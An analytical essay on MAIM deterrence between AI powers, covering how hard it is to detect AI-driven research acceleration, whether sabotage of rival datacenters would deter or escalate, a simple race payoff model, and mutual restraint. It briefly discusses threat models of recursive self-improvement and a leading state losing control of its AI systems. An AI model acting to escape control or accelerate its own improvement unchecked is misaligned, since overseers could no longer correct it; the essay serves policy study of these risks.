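This is still not a recursion as Hendrycks defines it, because people remain involved in the research, though how much they still contribute is unclear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same update, METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

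Researchers have begun to test this kind of judgment separately from coding skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 experts, who could use a coding agent but had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. It judges AI systems against the best human attempt at each task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, well short of the estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would score 50%.

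Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical about forecasts of full automation. He compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

If AI research still needs human judgment, "fully autonomous" is a poor red line. A company could automate nearly everything else, gain most of the speed and stay within the limit by having people choose the projects. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) similarly faulted the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

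A line based on speed would be harder to evade, and Anthropic has one. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which capabilities progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it had already met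 it.

These people were cooperating, had a numerical threshold and could discuss the data, yet they still could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. A foreign intelligence service would have less information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased internal models. Someone who tracked public releases could reasonably have concluded that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed, which is close to Arnold's false negative.

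Spies might obtain the internal data, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that the data would not settle the question. METR and Anthropic researchers both remained significantly uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The information that would show a rival how close a laboratory is to a recursion is often the same information that would help the rival catch up, which is Arnold's point about spying and stealing. An automated inspector that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" could keep the secrets, but both states would first have to agree on the definition programmed into it.

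The same evidence supports Hendrycks on speed. Anthropic's acceleration built up over about a year, and outsiders learned of it while people were still doing part of the research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Under either extrapolation, rivals would have months rather than days, but some of those months have already passed without agreement on a red line.

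Governments could also act against their own laboratories. In November 2026, Reason reported that US congressman Greg Casar had called a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Taken literally, that definition might cover much of what Anthropic already does, and Lorica notes that regulators have not settled what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A national ban would at least put the red line in writing. The government could also compel its companies to hand over evidence, including what Anthropic withheld from the public, which a rival state cannot do. The rival would still have to decide whether to believe the government's findings.

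## Would the threat deter a race or start a war?

Suppose two rivals could recognize an intelligence recursion and had agreed that neither would tolerate one. To deter the leading state, the threat of sabotage would still have to outweigh what that state hoped to gain, and the other state would have to be willing to carry out the threat. Both conditions depend on how much power superintelligence would bring.

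### How large is the prize?

MAIM's advocates think the winner of an AI race could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this for three reasons. AI may improve gradually, so that nobody gets far ahead. China could probably stay competitive by stealing an American model. And nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to retaliate, as Fearon also argues.

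Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could overwhelm one at level 29. They also think a wide gap would be hard to open, because catching up takes fewer resources than advancing the frontier, and because most AI companies have reached only the second or third level on a five-level security scale. Only the fifth would stop a determined theft by a well-resourced state.

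Mazarr adds that discoveries may take years to turn into power, because scientists have to validate them and factories have to produce the goods.

Hendrycks and Khoja point to the recursion in reply, and say that states cannot stake their security on AI companies being wrong about automated research. The dispute is over whether a recursion would widen the gap faster than theft and imitation could close it. Delaney notes that China has less computing power to run stolen models on, so theft might not be enough. Mazarr's point about factories holds even during a recursion, because a five-year lead in research does not give a state a five-year lead in missiles, though the point applies less to cyberweapons, which need no factory.

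Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a very fast recursion might leave nobody with an advantage, because the leader could lose control of its systems. That risk is a reason for the leader not to race, but it would give a rival a different reason to attack.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delay rather than failure. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Destroying hardware thoroughly is difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. AI chips are spread across sites with different equipment and operators, and he expects operators to contain an attack before it reaches most of the chips.

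Abecassis has also watched two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which people act out a crisis. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. Abecassis calls this a limited sample. The games are also weak evidence of how well sabotage works, because the people running them have to decide its effects. They are better evidence of what players choose to do under attack, which in these games was to continue development.

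Attacks on datacenters also leave knowledge intact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed huge datacenters to build models better than today's best. A reader commenting on Delaney's review notes that if training became three times as efficient each year, a model that cost a billion dollars to train would cost about $4 million five years later. A rival would struggle to find a project that small, let alone disable it.

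Abecassis concludes that delay is too weak a threat to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. This doesn't quite follow if dominance depends on the size of the state's lead over its rivals. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back six months. Its rival can then begin a recursion at the same time, and the leader loses its chance of dominance even though superintelligence is still coming. The threat of delay could therefore be enough for China, which is close behind, but it would do much less for Russia, which has little prospect of catching up. It would also fail if the leader sabotaged its rival in return, as players did in the exercises, and both slowed down equally.

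### Would fear of retaliation deter the saboteur?

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to consider how the rival would respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat as evidence that deterrence can work without a precise red line. But an ambiguous nuclear threat that protects the American power grid may also protect the datacenters connected to it, unless the threat is too vague, in which case it is poor evidence that ambiguity deters. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a saboteur could safely spoil a training run because doing so is far less serious than blacking out a country. That is plausible for the lower steps of the escalation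 ladder, but those are also the attacks most likely to cause only a short delay.

More destructive attacks carry more risk. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack may not need to hit that many, since stopping one recursion might only require disabling a few datacenters. But even a small missile strike could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Delaney notes that the United States apparently has no way to know that an incoming warhead on a Chinese long-range missile is conventional.

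The leader could exploit this fear by threatening all-out retaliation against any maiming attack. The commenter who defended the MAIM paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay called this "effective hardening". The threat would protect a project without physical fortification. The commenter considered it a plausible but destabilizing way to subvert MAIM.

Iran's bombing of Amazon datacenters in the Gulf in March 2026 shows that governments will treat commercial datacenters as military targets. But Iran was already at war, and the datacenters were in countries without nuclear weapons, so the bombing is weak evidence about whether China would start a war with the United States over a training run.

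Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. Even if they are right, carrying out the threat is safe only if the sabotaged state also sees it as self-defence.

### What does a state gain by holding back?

The RAND analysts have another objection, which would apply even if sabotage were very likely to work. They write, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting AI development "would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, namely the loss of the programme. A state that would lose its programme either way might as well keep developing AI and risk the attack.

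A simple calculation shows when this holds. Let *p* be the chance that rivals stop the project, *V* the value of the prize, *k* the added cost of trying and being stopped, and *B* the value of holding back. A state that cares only about the average outcome will race if:

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pk* > *B*

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The prize is worth 100 in every case.

| Case | *p* | *k* | *B* | Value of racing | Better choice |
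|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to lose | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Race |
| Failure carries an added cost | 0.9 | 12 | 0 | −0.8 | Hold back |
| Holding back has value | 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Hold back |
| Costly protection improves the odds | 0.8 | 12 | 0 | 10.4 | Race |

The RAND objection concerns a state that would be no worse off if it raced and failed than if it gave up. Such a state would race despite a 90% chance of failure.

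Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, even if nobody attacked, and would face increasingly severe interventions if it persisted. Both would raise *k*. They also want states to tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion. A state that avoided those methods could go on developing and selling ordinary AI, which raises *B*. This is their better answer because, if they are right, a state can hold back without losing its programme.

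Either change could be undone. Spending on protection raises *k*, but protection that works also lowers *p*. In the last row of the table, cutting the chance of being stopped from 90% to 80% is enough to make racing worthwhile again. The value of holding back, *B*, depends on the rival holding back too. If a state saw a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 to a secret foreign project, and thought racing would prevent this, *B* would fall from 20 to 8 and racing would again be the better choice in the third row. Earlier red lines, such as the limits on computing power that Abecassis favours, would also reduce *B* because they would forbid more ordinary development.

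The enormous stakes that would drive a rival to sabotage would also drive the leader to race. If *V* were 1,000 rather than 100, racing with a 90% chance of failure would still be worth 100 on average, and *k* would have to exceed 111 to deter it. Abecassis expects that states would then have to turn from denial to punishment, which makes uncontrolled escalation more likely. He concedes that leaders are often more cautious than this calculation implies, and might refuse a gamble that is favourable on average. But fear or ambition could make them take risks they would normally refuse, and a government may be reluctant to restrain private companies that it thinks are its best chance of winning.

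Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races despite the threat. A rival that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what those steps are. If the milder attacks had already failed, open military action would be the main option left.

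### A hair-trigger balance

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, unable to tell when the critical moment had come. Mazarr added that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. The leader therefore has a reason to hurry, and its rival, expecting this, has a reason to attack sooner.

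The milder options, cyberattacks and covert sabotage, may also stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a well-funded project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its security flaws, while better surveillance kept saboteurs out. MAIM would then rest on the threat of missiles alone. They imagine a state that wrongly believes a datacenter is training its rival's most advanced system, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. To keep its threat credible, the state considers firing missiles at the datacenter.

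MAIM's advocates want projects to stay exposed partly to avoid this outcome. But a company that fixes its software to keep out criminals also makes cyberattacks by foreign governments harder, so the milder options could disappear even if no government decides to break out.

### How likely are sabotage and war?

In his reconstruction, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect a near-total loss of power, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps happen.

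These probabilities are one analyst's judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points increases their product to 39%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 15%. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China seriously delays American AI and the United States does not back down. Much of the danger comes from that outcome, though it would not always lead to war.

The six-month criterion keeps minor hacking from counting as success. But because Delaney applies it to delays caused by attacks, the second condition would fail if the threat worked so well that the United States never raced, since China would have no need to attack. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race, but his multiplication does not capture this well.

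One reader of Delaney's review proposed 90%, 95% and 70%, for a combined probability of about 60%. This differs from Delaney's estimate mainly because of the second number, which for this reader covers low-level sabotage such as cyberattacks. The reader put direct strikes at only 20%. Another reader thought Delaney's 70% was too high, because Chinese leaders would find the danger outlandish and their own technology companies would always assure them that China was close behind.

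To assess the risk of war, Burdette and Demelash apply a list of the factors behind preventive attacks to three AGI scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival's.

That result is awkward for MAIM, in which the laggard usually attacks the leader. If a state that already has AGI is more likely to attack, exposed datacenters endanger the states trying to catch up. The leader could disable their projects one after another, and MAIM's advice not to harden datacenters would make this easier.

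In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and his colleagues among those who think it least likely. The likelihood depends heavily on what leaders come to believe about AI. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. He writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, that explaining how powerful AI could become might itself make war more likely. MAIM cannot avoid this dilemma, because nobody will threaten a project they think is harmless.

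### Safer than what?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to these warnings, as they do to the one about poor visibility, that any race to superintelligence carries such dangers. They add that MAIM's measures would make such a race less chaotic.

This is persuasive if the alternative is an unmanaged rivalry in which states are already sabotaging each other. Governments that had discussed what they would not tolerate and built their datacenters far from cities would probably be safer than governments that had done neither. Hendrycks and Khoja also reasonably argue that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work.

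But the reply assumes that states would resort to sabotage by default. Delaney's figures give a 58% chance that China never seriously delays American AI, and Mazarr sees little sign that either government is thinking in these terms. If the two governments would otherwise have left each other alone, preparing and announcing attacks would create a danger rather than manage an existing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say they cannot determine whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

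Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states know least about each other's capabilities and intentions. If she is right, delaying superintelligence for some years would prolong that period. Her remedy, however, is fast development that rivals can observe, and so far they can observe little.

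The harder comparison is with mutual restraint, in which states agree to limit dangerous development or promise not to attack each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own figures support this. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 if neither side races and 4 if it races alone. Because they doubt that winning would bring dominance, they lower the 4 to 3, which removes the incentive to race against a state that holds back. But if the other side races, a state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by abstaining. Restraint therefore depends on each side's confidence that the other will hold back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also call for verification and strong enforcement.

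Shared dangers might make agreement easier. The simplest model in Philip Root's RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* ended in mutual sabotage, but the study finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

Restraint can also be combined with force. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the Kreps volume that threatening a state for breaking agreed safety standards differs from threatening it because no standards exist. He would begin with trade measures and access to chips, and keep military threats for extreme cases. Under MAIM, the threat is supposed to produce the agreement, whereas Brundage would have the agreement come first, so that a state at least knows what it must do to avoid attack.

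Patell and Guest consider a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI against another state's survival. They give two reasons rivals might doubt it. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far more powerful, and a later government might have different aims. They think a credible promise would be very difficult to make if American dominance were certain. But a rival may be unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether the United States would abuse it. In that case, the promise only has to reassure the rival enough to keep it from going to war. Patell and Guest criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence and not asking whether states could build that trust.

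MAIM and mutual restraint would need much of the same monitoring, and they differ most when the results are unclear. A state following MAIM would be inclined to begin limited sabotage, while a state that had promised restraint would be inclined to ask questions and wait. Waiting is safer if the alarm is false, but if a recursion has begun, a state that waits could lose its only chance to interfere.
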